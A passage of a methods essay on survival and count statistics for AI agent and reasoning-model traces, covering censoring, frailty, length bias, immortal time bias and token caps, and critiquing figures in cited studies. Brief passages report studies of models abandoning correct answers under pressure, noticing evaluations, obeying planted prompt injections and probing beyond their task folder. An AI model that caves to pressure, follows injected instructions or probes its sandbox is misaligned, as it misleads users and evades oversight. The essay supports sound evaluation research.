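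The 17 is probably an average of the medians in each condition, with the full length used as the median wherever most agents waited. The exact figure, 16.98, is midway between the averages for conditions with and without visible peers (16.97 and 16.99). The companion study's median of 14.8 steps has the same problem, since 76% of its agents never claimed.

### The first wrong answer under pressure

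Censoring is a better description when the pressure on the model could have continued. In *Time-To-Inconsistency*, Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025) took questions that a model had answered correctly and challenged the answer up to eight times. Some challenges were just "Are you sure?", while others included a claim of expertise or a specific wrong answer. The event is the first wrong answer. A model that is still correct after eight rounds might have answered wrongly in a ninth.

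The study used 700 questions and nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek R1, and analysed 36,951 rounds. Its main features measure drift, the change in meaning from one challenge to the next. Drift equals one minus the cosine similarity of the two challenges' embeddings (lists of numbers that represent meaning), and cumulative drift is the total so far.

In the latest version, which Li and colleagues posted in February 2026, abrupt drift is the strongest predictor of failure. For GPT-4o its hazard ratio is about 4.7 and its acceleration factor about 0.15. Cumulative drift appears protective, lengthening the time to the first wrong answer by a factor of 1.4 to 2.6.

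Both results are hard to interpret. The challenges have fixed wording apart from the inserted wrong answer, so drift depends mostly on the order of the challenges. A high hazard ratio may therefore partly reflect how persuasive certain challenges are. Also, if the drift values were not rescaled, the hazard ratio of 4.7 is for a change of one whole unit, and a change of 0.2 would raise the hazard by only 36%.

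The protective effect may largely be an artefact of conversation length, because the AFT models summarise drift over the whole conversation and longer conversations have more time to accumulate it. If each new challenge adds 0.5, a conversation that fails at round 2 has a total of 0.5 and one that survives all eight rounds has 3.5, even if drift has no effect. The Cox model avoids this problem by comparing conversations at the same round, and it also showed a protective effect. Li and colleagues suggest that models adapt, but the conversations that survive several abrupt changes may be those in which the model was sure of its answer from the start.

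Li and colleagues recommend AFT models because these had a much lower average Brier score (the mean squared error of the predicted probabilities) than the Cox models, 0.18 versus 0.34. They attribute the gap to non-proportional hazards, which a Schoenfeld test detected for abrupt drift (p = 0.03).

The scores look doubtful, though. The Cox model scored 0.446 at round 8, worse than the 0.25 that a constant prediction of 50% would score. At the same round, a log-normal AFT model scored 0.000, which would require perfect prediction, even though 52 of the 140 test conversations in the study's monitoring experiment never failed. An error in calculating the predictions or scores seems more likely than such a large difference between the models, because the two types of model ranked conversations by risk almost equally well, with concordance (the share of pairs in the right order) of 0.86 and 0.87.

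The monitoring experiment shows how a fitted survival curve can be useful during a run. At round $t$, the predicted chance of failure within the next two rounds is

$$1 - \frac{\hat S(t+2)}{\hat S(t)}.$$

An alarm based on this number went off before the first wrong answer in 76% of the conversations that failed, and it also went off in 19% of those that didn't fail. For a simple threshold on drift, the figures were 62% and 32%. A live monitor could use only the drift up to the current round, so its results would match these only if the experiment also used only that drift.

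### Pooled hazards that fall

Differences between runs can also change the shape of the hazard. Suppose that half of all tasks have a hazard of 10% per step and the other half 1%, and that neither ever changes. Runs on the risky tasks leave sooner, so the remaining runs are increasingly on safe ones:

| Step | Share of remaining runs on risky tasks | Pooled hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5.5% |
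| 11 | 28% | 3.5% |
| 21 | 13% | 2.2% |

The pooled hazard falls by more than half, although no run becomes safer. An evaluator who saw only the last column might conclude that agents become safer after the early steps. The high early hazard and low later hazard in the marshmallow studies must come partly from this effect, because the agents with child and craving personas left first.

The same selection affects other averages over surviving runs. Bogdanov and colleagues plotted the average share of peers that the agents still waiting had seen claim. This share can't fall for a single agent, but the average fell in some conditions because agents with many claiming peers were more likely to claim and leave the waiting group.

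A similar question arises when the unit is task length. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, drew the conclusion in the title from Weibull fits to success rates on tasks of different lengths. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that a Weibull or log-logistic curve of this kind cannot rule out a hazard that rises within each task, however precisely the curve is measured.

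### Frailty and repeated runs

The usual remedy is to add a term for unobserved differences, called a frailty or random effect. In the row-per-step model, every task $j$ gets its own shift $u_j$:

$$\log\frac{h_{ij}(t)}{1-h_{ij}(t)} = \alpha_t + \beta^\top X_{ij}(t) + u_j, \qquad u_j \sim N(0, \sigma^2).$$

The intercepts $\alpha_t$ then describe how the hazard changes within a typical task, and $\sigma$ measures how much tasks differ.

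In continuous time, the frailty is a number $\theta$ that multiplies the hazard, so the survival function becomes $S(t)^{\theta}$. *Learning to Orchestrate Agents under Uncertainty* (2026) uses $\theta$ to represent the hidden difficulty of a task that several agents attempt. The agents' completion times are independent given $\theta$, but dependent when $\theta$ is unknown, because a slow first agent suggests a hard task.

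Frailty may matter more for the shape of the hazard than for the effects of known factors. In a study of attendance at breast cancer screening, *A general class of shared gamma frailty models for risk prediction* (2026) found that ordinary logistic regression gave effects similar in direction and size to those from frailty models. But logistic regression couldn't show how much individuals differed or predict an individual's risk. *Rethinking Individual Risk and Aggregation in Survival Analysis* (2026) points out that a frailty term, being a single multiplier, can't represent differences in timing, such as one task that is risky at the start and another at the end.

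With only one run per task, the estimated frailty depends heavily on the assumed form of the model. A mixture of tasks with different constant hazards can produce exactly the same distribution of run lengths as a single falling hazard shared by all tasks. Repeated runs of each task can distinguish the two models. In the example above, 47% of runs survive 20 steps. If all tasks were alike, two runs of the same task would both survive that long in 0.47², or 22%, of cases. With the mixture, both survive in 34% of cases, because a task that one run survives probably has a low hazard.

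Zhao turns this into a check that needs no frailty model, only independent runs of each task. Let $P_j(t)$ be the probability that a run of task $j$ has had no event by step $t$, and calculate

$$D(t) = E\left[P_j(2t) - P_j(t)^2\right].$$

The first term is the share of runs that survive $2t$ steps, and the second is the share of pairs of runs on the same task that both survive $t$ steps. If every task has a constant hazard, $D$ is zero. In the mixture, both terms are 34% at $t = 20$. If all tasks shared the falling hazard instead, $D$ would be 34% − 22% = 12%. A negative value means that on at least some tasks more hazard accumulates in the second $t$ steps than in the first.

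Zhao found a strongly negative $D(24)$ when Qwen3-8B worked through 48-step chains of simple calculations, with the first error as the event. The value was −0.495, with a 95% interval from −0.552 to −0.438.

The same experiments revealed a problem with comparing tasks of different lengths. Zhao gave the model 100 chains, each in a 24-step version and a 48-step version that began with the same 24 steps, and ran each version eight times. The model got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version, but in only 573 of 800 runs of the long one. Three further experiments found the same effect, including one with a second model, gpt-oss-20b. The longer lists of numbers in the prompt accounted for most of the effect on Qwen3-8B and about half on gpt-oss-20b. The hazard at a given step can therefore depend on the length of the whole task, which a frailty term independent of task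 length does not allow for.

This matters for data that record only whether each run succeeded. If the cumulative hazard of a task of length $t$ is $\theta\,(t/s)^k$, the chance that two runs both succeed equals the chance that one run succeeds on a task $2^{1/k}$ times as long. The hazard rises during the task if $k$ is above 1. Zhao used this relation to estimate $k$ from repeated runs in two releases of METR's data and found no evidence of a falling hazard. When the analysis used only pairs of runs from different batches, which are less likely to share a fault, the hazard rose for all five frontier models in the older release and for three of five in the newer one.

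These estimates describe what happens within a task only if the early steps of long tasks are no harder than those of short ones. In the calculation experiments, the early steps of long tasks were harder. Success data alone usually can't reveal this difference. Zhao recommends that benchmarks with repeated runs also record whether each run is still correct at a fixed checkpoint, and include tasks of different lengths that start with the same steps.

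## Counting behaviours in traces of unequal length

Most of the events discussed so far can happen only once in a run, and many of them end it. Backtracking, self-checking, remarks about being tested and most rule violations can happen repeatedly without ending the run. How often they seem to occur depends on how the evaluator accounts for differences in trace length.

### Four measures of frequency

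Suppose a behaviour has a constant 2% chance of occurring at every step. The table compares traces of 20 steps with traces of 40.

| Measure | 20 steps | 40 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Share of traces with at least one occurrence | 33% | 55% |
| Mean count per trace | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Rate per step | 2% | 2% |
| Mean step of the first occurrence, among traces that have one | 9.8 | 17.8 |

Only the rate shows that the tendency is the same in both groups. The share and the count are still useful because longer runs do carry more risk for the person who runs them. The last row is the most misleading, since a 20-step trace can't have its first occurrence at step 30. Estimating the hazard of the first occurrence avoids this because every trace counts for the steps it lasted.

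When a behaviour is rare, the share of traces that show it is almost proportional to trace length. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models* (2026) found that models treated the interaction as an evaluation in 2.7% of traces when a cue came from the user and in 0.9% when it came through a tool. A threefold difference in trace length would be enough to produce that gap. *Lie to Me* (2026), which measures how often reasoning models acknowledge hints, also reports median trace lengths. GPT-OSS-120B, with a median of 951 reasoning tokens, acknowledged hints in 84.9% of cases, while OLMo-3-7B-Think, with a median of 3,818, did so in 56.9%. Length therefore does not explain that ranking, though it could still matter within each model.

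Several recent studies report counts per trace. *CEDAR-GRPO* (2026) averages the number of backtracks per trace. *VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) defines "self-correction frequency" as the number of markers per trace and does not divide by length. For three models whose full reasoning is hidden, it counts markers in the reasoning summaries instead, so a low count may only mean that the summary was short.

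*Workerville* (2026) reports the share of agent episodes that were unsafe and the mean number of triggering events among the unsafe ones. Both numbers are needed to calculate the mean number of events per episode. If 10% of episodes are unsafe, with a mean of three events, there are 0.3 events per episode overall. If 50% are unsafe, with a mean of 1.5 events, there are 0.75 per episode overall, even though the mean among unsafe episodes has halved.

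### When a rate per token misleads

Dividing by length works well if the behaviour is about equally likely everywhere in the trace. *The hazard of using the Poisson model* gives the same warning for medical studies, where using a single rate per unit of time assumes that the event rate is constant. Suppose a model always checks its answer once, just before finishing. Its rate is 0.5 checks per thousand tokens in a 2,000-token trace and 0.1 in a 10,000-token trace. The count per trace is the better measure here because it is the same in both.

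A behaviour can also lengthen the trace. If a solution takes 2,000 tokens without backtracking and each backtrack adds 500, one backtrack gives a rate of 0.4 per thousand tokens and twenty give 1.67. The count rises twentyfold but the rate rises only about fourfold, and it stays below 2 however often the model backtracks.

The numerator and denominator of a rate should cover the same text. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) handles length better than most papers. It reports both the number of backtracks per 1,000 tokens and the share of traces with at least one, using a phrase list fixed in advance. But it counts phrases only in the reasoning and divides by the token count of the whole output, so a long final answer lowers the rate.

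The average rate of a behaviour also depends on how traces are weighted. If a 10-step trace and a 90-step trace each contain one occurrence, the pooled rate is 2 in 100 steps, or 2%. The mean of the two separate rates is 5.6%, because it gives the short trace as much weight as the long one.

For some rule violations, the right measure of exposure is the number of opportunities to commit them. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) planted cues that might lead agents astray and recorded whether each cue's text reached the agent. In its test of prompt injection (instructions hidden in material the agent reads), the cue reached the agent in 53.4% of 33,814 runs. The agent failed in 20.4% of those runs and in 0.2% of the others, or about 11% overall. An agent that reads little would look safe by the overall rate, even if it often failed when a cue did reach it.

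### Backtracking in right and wrong answers

Length matters most when a study compares successes with failures, because failed runs tend to be longer. *Understanding Code Agent Behaviour* (2025) found that failed coding runs had 13% to 83% more steps than successful ones, depending on the agent and benchmark. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents* (2026), incorrect runs were 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as correct ones. A behaviour that occurs at a constant rate will therefore appear more times in failed runs, even if it does no harm.

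Longer traces often come from harder attempts. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) found that the correlation between length and accuracy for Qwen3-4B was −0.25 overall, but about zero among traces that followed the same plan.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *The Shape of Overthinking*, studied 6,000 traces that Qwen3-8B wrote on 60 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The same model, with thinking off, scored each line for backtracking. They grouped successive backtracks into a burst when they started at most 500 words apart, and concluded that wrong traces contain more bursts of two or more backtracks. The table's columns show right traces, wrong traces and the ratio, in that order.

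| Problems | Median words | Bursts, lower threshold | Bursts, higher threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 5,752 / 14,898 (2.6) | 1.90 / 4.78 (2.5) | 1.21 / 3.99 (3.3) |
| AIME 2025 | 6,385 / 14,627 (2.3) | 2.26 / 4.52 (2.0) | 1.42 / 3.36 (2.4) |

At the lower threshold, length accounts for the whole difference in bursts. At the higher threshold, wrong traces have about 27% more bursts per word on the 2024 problems and 3% more on the 2025 problems. These figures are rough because they come from dividing a mean count by a median length.

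The average share of backtracks that fall inside bursts depends on trace length, even though it is a proportion, because traces with no backtracks count as zero. At the higher threshold, 20% to 23% of correct traces on the 2024 problems have no backtracks, compared with 1% to 2% of incorrect ones. Excluding traces without backtracks narrows the gap between correct and incorrect traces from about 0.31 to 0.20.

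Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi also adjust for length by dividing each trace into twenty equal parts. At the lower thresholds, backtracks made up 4% to 5% of lines in the last part of correct traces on the 2024 problems, compared with 21% to 25% in wrong traces. On the 2025 problems, they made up about 3% in correct traces and 13% to 15% in wrong ones. This is good evidence that correct and wrong traces end differently. But a correct trace probably spends its last part confirming an answer, while a trace that hits a cap has no closing phase, so the same position in each may not be comparable.

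A filter that used only backtracks per 1,000 words raised accuracy on the 2024 problems from 73.2% to 78.3% and dropped 55% of traces. Wrong traces therefore seem to backtrack more per word, but by a smaller margin than in the raw counts.

### The mean cumulative count

The mean cumulative count is the average number of times a behaviour occurs per run up to a given length. It suits behaviours that recur in runs with unequal caps. *Cumulative burden of 144 conditions, critical care hospitalisation and premature mortality* uses it for illnesses in cancer patients, because cumulative incidence counts only each person's first occurrence.

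Let $e_j$ be the number of occurrences at length $t_j$ and $n_j$ the number of runs at risk. Let $\hat S(t_j^-)$ be the Kaplan–Meier estimate that a run has not yet finished by itself just before $t_j$. The estimate is

$$\hat M(t) = \sum_{t_j \le t} \hat S(t_j^-)\,\frac{e_j}{n_j}.$$

*Parametric Estimation of the Mean Number of Events* credits the nonparametric estimator to Cook and Lawless. A run stays in the risk set after the behaviour occurs, because it can happen again. Suppose that among the ten invented runs, G backtracks at 5 and 6 thousand tokens, I at 3, 6 and 8 thousand, and J at 8 thousand.

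| Length (thousand tokens) | At risk | Backtracks | Still running before | Added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 0.800 | 0.100 |
| 5 | 6 | 1 | 0.686 | 0.114 |
| 6 | 5 | 2 | 0.686 | 0.274 |
| 8 | 3 | 2 | 0.411 | 0.274 |

If every run had a cap of 10 thousand tokens, the expected count would be 0.76 backtracks per run. The raw average is lower, at 0.6, because caps stopped runs C, E and H before any later backtracks could be counted. *Analysis of recurrent events in cluster randomised trials* uses a simpler formula without the survival factor. Here it gives 1.36, the expected count by 10 thousand tokens if no run finished earlier.

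The method assumes independent censoring, so it fails if a monitor stops runs because they backtrack often. The count also falls when runs finish sooner, even if the rate stays the same, so it is best to report the survival curve alongside the count. Analysts can relate the count itself to features of a run using the regression method in *Pseudo-value Based Mean Cumulative Count Regression* (2026).

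### Length-biased sampling

Reviewers of agent logs can introduce length bias when they select traces, before they count any behaviours. *Pseudo‐Observation Approach for Length‐Biased Cox Proportional Hazards Model* defines length-biased sampling as sampling in which the chance of selecting a case is proportional to its length. This happens whenever a reviewer draws random steps or messages and then looks at the traces they came from.

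Suppose half of all traces have 10 steps and half have 90. The mean length is 50, but 90% of steps lie in long traces. A randomly drawn step therefore comes from a trace with an expected length of 0.1 × 10 + 0.9 × 90 = 82 steps. In general, for a trace length $L$ with mean $\mu$ and variance $\sigma^2$, this expected length is

$$\frac{E[L^2]}{E[L]} = \mu + \frac{\sigma^2}{\mu}.$$

If half the traces in an evaluation have 10 steps and half have 90, and each step has an independent 2% chance of showing a behaviour, the behaviour will appear at least once in about 18% of the short traces and 84% of the long ones, or 51% of all traces. A reviewer who picks steps at random and reads the whole trace around each will find it in about 77% of the traces they read, because 90% of the steps are in long traces.

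Weighting each sampled trace by the inverse of its length corrects this. If $Y_i$ is 1 when the trace around sampled step $i$ shows the behaviour, and $L_i$ is the length of that trace, the estimated share of traces is

$$\hat p = \frac{\sum_i Y_i / L_i}{\sum_i 1/L_i}.$$

Among 100 sampled steps, we expect 10 from short traces, with a weight of 1/10 each, and 90 from long traces, with a weight of 1/90 each. Both groups then have a total weight of 1, as they should. Because half the weight falls on only 10 steps, the correction reduces precision to about that of 36 equally weighted steps.

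A reviewer estimating the share of steps that show a behaviour, rather than the share of traces, needs no weights if they sample uniformly from all steps. If the reviewer instead draws traces at random and judges one random step from each, they need to weight each step by the length of its trace.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) sampled by step, drawing 998,481 random tool calls from customers' use of Claude. Of these, 73% appeared to have a human in the loop. Anthropic notes that this sampling over-represents deployments with many sequential calls, but it can't reliably link calls into sessions, so it can't reweight them to correct for this. Human involvement was 87% for calls on the simplest tasks and 67% for calls on complex ones. If complex tasks take more calls, the share of tasks with a human in the loop is probably above 73%.

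A sample of the agents running at a given moment also over-represents long runs. Hospital surveys have the same problem because they record the patients present on one day. Vicentini, Bordino and colleagues (2025), in *Application of an updated methodology to estimate the burden of healthcare-associated infections*, weighted each patient by 1/(days since admission + 1), which lowered the estimated share with an infection from 6.46% to 2.49%. Doerken, Zingg and colleagues (2019), in *Abstracts from the 5th International Conference on Prevention & Infection Control*, weighted follow-up data from Geneva, which lowered the estimated mean stay from 47 days to 12. An evaluator can usually wait for the sampled runs to finish and compute the weights from their full lengths.

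### Immortal time bias

A trace has to last long enough to show a behaviour, so sorting traces by whether they ever showed it puts more long traces in the group that did. Epidemiologists call this immortal time bias. *Illustrating the structures of bias from immortal time using directed acyclic graphs* explains it using the example of Nobel Prize winners, who must survive from their discovery until the award to count as winners, while scientists in the comparison group don't have to survive for any such period.

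Suppose an agent has a 5% chance of failing at each step, and a failure ends the run. If it doesn't fail, it has a 5% chance of checking its work, and the check has no effect. Of 1,000 runs, about 487 include a check. These runs last 30.3 steps on average, and the others last 10.3. A run lasts another 20 steps on average after its first check, the same as a new run, yet comparing the two groups makes checking look very beneficial.

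The error comes from crediting the steps before the first check to the group that checked:

| How the steps are sorted | Failure rate, checked | Failure rate, not checked |
|---|---|---|
| By whether the run ever checked | 3.3% | 9.8% |
| By whether it had checked yet | 5.0% | 5.0% |

The second row uses a time-varying covariate, which is 0 until the first check and 1 afterwards. It adds one column to the row-per-step regression described earlier.

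Landmark analysis is the other remedy. The evaluator chooses a length, drops runs that ended before it, groups the rest by what they had done by that point, and compares only what happens later. With a landmark after step 10, 599 of the 1,000 runs remain, and both groups last another 20 steps on average. The method discards 40% of the runs here and ignores checks made after the landmark.

Choosing a landmark is difficult, and *Addressing immortal time bias in precision medicine* warns that a landmark that works well in one study may not suit another. *Cutaneous immune-related adverse events independently predict overall survival* used the median onset time of the side effect it studied. *Early objective response to avelumab treatment is associated with improved overall survival* used landmarks at 7 and 13 weeks, as well as a time-varying covariate. Agreement between the landmark and time-varying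 analyses is reassuring, but neither removes ordinary confounding. For example, an agent may check its work because something has already gone wrong.

Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi in effect ran a landmark analysis when they predicted wrong answers using only the backtracks before a fixed word count. With a 2,000-word cutoff, dropping the 22% of traces flagged as likely wrong on the 2024 problems left accuracy almost unchanged, at 73.5% compared with 73.2% without a filter. Accuracy was 68.2% with a 5,000-word cutoff and 73.9% with an 8,000-word cutoff. It reached 79.4% at 12,000 words, but most correct traces had finished by then, and dropping every trace longer than 12,000 words gave 80.6%. Early bursts of backtracking carried some statistically significant information, but much less than the comparison of complete traces suggests.

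*Do AI Agents need Preventive Care?* (Jiang and Colditz, 2026) used a time-varying covariate from the start. The study followed 200 agents through the same 18 tasks and recorded "curiosity" (opening a file in the task folder that the task didn't need) and "probing" (going beyond the folder or inspecting the system). Curiosity counted only if it came before the first probe in the task. The regression adjusted for the model, the task and the number of commands so far, so it compared agents at similar points in their traces.

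The odds of probing were 1.96 times as high in agents that had been curious earlier in the same task as in agents that had never been curious (95% interval 1.08 to 3.55). Jiang and Colditz estimate that preventing curiosity could avoid a quarter of probing events if the link is causal. Causality is a strong assumption here, because a general tendency to explore could cause both behaviours.

When the outcome is correctness, the bias can make a behaviour look harmful, since longer traces are more often wrong. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) examined traces in which a model switched strategy mid-trace. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, 2.57% of traces with a switch were correct, compared with 16.44% of those without one.

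Most of the accuracy gap between traces with and without a switch comes from mixing problem types. About 83% of the traces with a switch were attempts at sliding-block puzzles, which the model almost never solved. Even if switching made no difference within any problem type, traces with a switch would be correct only 5.2% of the time. On mathematics alone, accuracy was 14.4% with a switch and 32.7% without, and a regression comparing attempts at the same problem reduced the difference to 8.3 percentage points. The regression adjusts for sampling temperature but not for length, so part of the remaining gap may reflect attempts that were already going badly.

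d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro avoided the sorting problem in another test by prompting the model to reconsider on every problem. Accuracy on mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%.

### Contradictions in elaborate rationales

In *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, the study of agents waiting for a larger reward, Bogdanov and colleagues analysed 13,780 rationales that agents wrote just before claiming the smaller reward. A rationale counted as contradictory if it contained both a statement in favour of waiting and one in favour of claiming. They report that longer deliberation goes with more contradiction, and advise against treating elaborate reasoning as a sign of reliability.

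| Reasoning markers per 100 words | Contradictory rationales |
|---|---|
| Lowest quarter | 0.43% |
| Second quarter | 1.54% |
| Third quarter | 1.15% |
| Highest quarter | 1.89% |

The highest rate is 4.4 times the lowest. If nearly every rationale contains a statement in favour of claiming, a contradiction needs only one statement in favour of waiting. The chance of finding one is roughly proportional to length, so rationales 4.4 times as long would produce the whole difference. If both kinds of statement are rare, the chance of finding both grows with the square of length, and rationales only 2.1 times as long would be enough. Length differences of that size are plausible, but the study doesn't report how long the rationales were.

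The quarters sort rationales by the density of marker words such as "because", "if" and "but", not by length. At about three markers per 100 words, close to the study's average, more than half of 20-word rationales would contain none and fall into the lowest quarter. A 20-word rationale with one marker would have a density of 5 per 100 words and rank near the top. Short rationales in the lowest quarter could explain why the main jump comes between the first and second quarters. The results don't rise steadily after that, and the difference between the second and highest quarters is compatible with chance (p = 0.26).

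The marker list also includes words that can be part of a contradiction. In "I should wait, but I'll eat it now", the "but" raises the density score. Differences between models may also contribute to the link between marker density and contradiction. Devstral Small wrote 9% of the rationales but, according to the published rates, nearly a third of the contradictory ones, and it had the second-highest marker density of the eight models.

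Even if we ignore these problems, the association is very weak, with a rank correlation of 0.04. It also includes only agents that gave in, so it can't show whether agents that reason at length are less likely to wait. A fairer test would compare rationales of similar length from the same model at the same step, and would not count "but" as a marker. Bogdanov and colleagues say they will release their logs and text features, which should make this test possible.

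## Comparing interventions that change trace length

Developers often change trace length deliberately by training a model to reason more briefly, prompting it to be concise, or raising a reasoning-effort setting so that it thinks for longer. If a cap stops some runs, these changes affect which runs finish as well as how good the answers are. The same experiment can then favour either the original or the changed model, depending on the cap and on which runs the evaluator counts.

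### How interventions change length

Training can shorten responses by penalising those that exceed the token cap. *Learn to Reason Efficiently with Adaptive Length-based Reward Shaping* (2025) first tests the simplest method, reinforcement learning in which every response over the limit counts as wrong. The limit was 8,192 tokens, far below the model's original 32,768. Token efficiency improved by 71%, while accuracy fell by 1.6 points on average and by 4.1 points on AIME. The limit stopped over 45% of responses at the start of training and still over 10% after 200 steps, so the model got no reward for solutions that needed more tokens. *DLER* (2025), from NVIDIA, uses the same penalty but attributes the lost accuracy to poor optimisation during training. Its improved procedure shortened outputs by over 70% and exceeded the accuracy of all previous baselines.

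Training can also change length as a side effect. One reward design in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length* (2025) made responses grow so fast that 52.9% overran the context window by step 54, and performance fell sharply. In *GlyphBench*, Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on games with a cap of about 32,000 tokens. Mean length fell from 12,100 to 7,700 tokens, and the truncation rate fell from 22.55% to 6.54%. The drop in truncation could therefore account for up to 16 percentage points of any gain in accuracy.

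Other methods act while the model is writing. *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression* (2025) shortens reasoning by adding a vector to the model's internal state. The early-exit method DEER stops the reasoning once the model is confident enough in a trial answer. However, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) found in *DiffAdapt* that DEER used 27.5% more tokens than a standard step-by-step prompt on Qwen3-4B, and 53.3% more on a distilled DeepSeek model, because it often ran to the cap. A fair comparison also has to count tokens that the user never sees, so *VERS* counts the tokens in DEER's discarded trial answers.

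Summarising an agent's earlier turns (context compaction) reduces the input to later calls, so the agent can take more steps within a fixed token budget. But a summary can omit details that the agent needs, which may raise its risk of error at each step.

All these interventions can alter a measured result along four paths:

- The risk per step changes, for example because the agent checks its work less often.
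- The number of steps changes, which gives the event more or fewer chances to happen.
- The share of runs that the cap stops changes, and with it the number of runs that score zero for being unfinished.
- The mix of finished runs changes, for example because more runs on hard tasks finish in time.

Longer reasoning doesn't always cause more truncation. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, ran the same models with reasoning on and off, keeping the weights, prompts and sampling settings the same. The cap was 32,768 tokens. These are the results for Qwen3-8B:

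| Benchmark | Mean tokens, on | Mean tokens, off | Truncation, on | Truncation, off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 16,058 | 5,005 | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| AMC (easier competition problems) | 10,376 | 2,269 | 2.3% | 3.5% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 9,458 | 1,922 | 0.2% | 2.3% |
| MATH-500 | 5,251 | 1,200 | 0.6% | 0.9% |
| MMLU-Pro (general knowledge) | 4,896 | 1,136 | 0.2% | 0.8% |

With reasoning on, the model wrote three to five times as many tokens, but truncation was higher only on AIME. Truncation depends on the longest responses, and a model whose responses are short on average can still produce a few that reach the cap. The 32B model showed a similar pattern. Its truncation rate on AIME was 7.9% with reasoning on and 4.6% with it off, while on GPQA-Diamond and MMLU-Pro the rate was higher with reasoning off.

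The 8B model scored 72.2% on AIME with reasoning and 19.4% without. Truncation can't explain this benefit, because the difference would be between 46 and 62 points even under the most extreme assumptions about the runs that reached the cap.

### An example with 100 tasks

Suppose an evaluator runs a baseline model and a version trained for brevity on the same 100 tasks. Under a tight cap, the baseline finishes 60 runs and gets 54 right, while the brief version finishes 95 and gets 76 right. When the evaluator raises the cap until every run finishes, the baseline gets 84 right and the brief version gets 80.

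| Measure | Baseline | Brief version | Difference (points) | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy among finished runs, tight cap | 90% | 80% | −10 | How far can a user trust an answer from each version? |
| Success over all runs, tight cap | 54% | 76% | +22 | Which version solves more tasks under this cap? |
| Success over all runs, high cap | 84% | 80% | −4 | Which version solves more tasks when length is no obstacle? |

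All three figures are correct. The success rate within the cap is the completion rate times the accuracy among finished runs: 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.54 for the baseline and 0.95 × 0.80 = 0.76 for the brief version. If we change one factor at a time and hold the other at its average across the two versions, the higher completion rate adds 0.35 × 0.85, or about 30 percentage points, and the lower accuracy subtracts 0.10 × 0.775, or about 8.

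Assuming the high cap only let the same runs continue, 30 of the 40 baseline runs stopped at the tight cap went on to succeed, compared with 4 of the brief version's 5.

A user under the tight cap may still prefer the baseline if wrong answers do enough harm. The brief version gives 22 more right answers but 13 more wrong ones (19 instead of 6). If a missing answer does no harm, the baseline is better when a wrong answer does more than 22/13, or about 1.7, times as much harm as a right answer does good.

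A similar reversal may have occurred in *On the Token Value Inequality in Efficient Reasoning*. The study trained Qwen3-8B for brevity and compared it with the original under a cap of 8,192 tokens. The last column shows the original model's results in Althoubi's tests, which used a cap four times as large.

| Benchmark | Original, 8,192 cap | Trained for brevity, 8,192 cap | Original, 32,768 cap |
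|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 89.2% | 94.2% | 95.7% |
| AMC | 71.1% | 81.9% | 89.6% |

Under the smaller cap, training appears to raise accuracy on AMC by almost 11 points. But the original model averaged over 10,000 tokens on AMC under a larger cap, so the smaller cap must have stopped many of its runs. Much of the gain probably comes from the trained model finishing more of its runs within the cap. The trained model averaged 2,265 tokens on AMC, so a larger cap would probably help it less than the original. The two studies used different prompts and settings, so a direct test would run both models under both caps.

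### Selection on completion

If both versions attempt the same tasks, or the evaluator assigns tasks at random, the two groups of runs start with the same mix of difficulty. But whether a run finishes depends on both the task and the intervention, so an evaluator who keeps only finished runs compares groups with different mixes of tasks, and random assignment no longer makes the comparison fair.

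The mix of easy and hard problems among finished runs can differ a lot. In *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025), a cap of 4,096 tokens stopped Qwen3-1.7B on 90% of hard logic puzzles but only 25% of easy ones. At those rates, the model would finish 75 of 100 easy puzzles and 10 of 100 hard ones. If its finished answers were right 96% of the time on easy puzzles and 60% on hard ones, it would get 78 of those 85 right, or 92%. A brief version that was just as accurate on each kind of puzzle but finished 90 of each would get 78% of its finished runs right. It would look 14 points worse despite finishing more than twice as many puzzles.

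*Phase-Conditioned Reward Shaping for Token-Efficient LLM Reasoning* (Chen, Zhou and Hu, 2026) reports enough data to check for this effect. The study compared two ways of penalising length when training a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using 1,379 questions with 16 responses each. The new method mostly eased the penalty on steps that set up the reasoning and raised it on exact repetition. Mean length fell by 3.1%, from 7,188 to 6,963 tokens, and accuracy was 62.07% with both methods. The share of responses that reached the 16,384-token cap was 14.2% with the old method and 12.4% with the new one. If none of those responses was correct, accuracy among finished responses was 72.3% with the old method and 70.9% with the new one. Under that assumption, dropping unfinished responses would have made the new method look 1.5 points worse, even though it finished more often and was equally accurate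 across all responses. Chen and colleagues avoided this by keeping every response in the denominator.

Selecting problems by failure causes the same difficulty. Althoubi measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem agree, which requires at least two wrong answers per problem. On MATH-500, the 8B model had that many on 25 problems with reasoning on and 117 with it off. Wrong answers agreed 13 percentage points more often with reasoning on. When Althoubi kept only the 21 problems that qualified in both modes, the difference fell to 8 points. Across all the benchmarks, the same restriction lowered the median difference only slightly, from 13 points to 12.

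Comparing only the tasks both versions finished also helps in the 100-task example. Suppose the brief version finished all 60 tasks the baseline finished and got 51 right, and also finished another 35 and got 25 of those right. On the shared 60, the brief version scores 85% and the baseline scores 90%, so half of the 10-point gap came from the additional, harder tasks. The 5-point difference applies only to tasks the baseline can finish under the tight cap, so it can't replace the result for all 100.

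When run length varies by chance, both versions may finish a task only because their runs happened to be short. An evaluator with repeated runs can avoid selecting for short runs by using one batch to choose the tasks that both versions finished, then comparing all runs of those tasks in another batch.

### Total effects and effects at equal length

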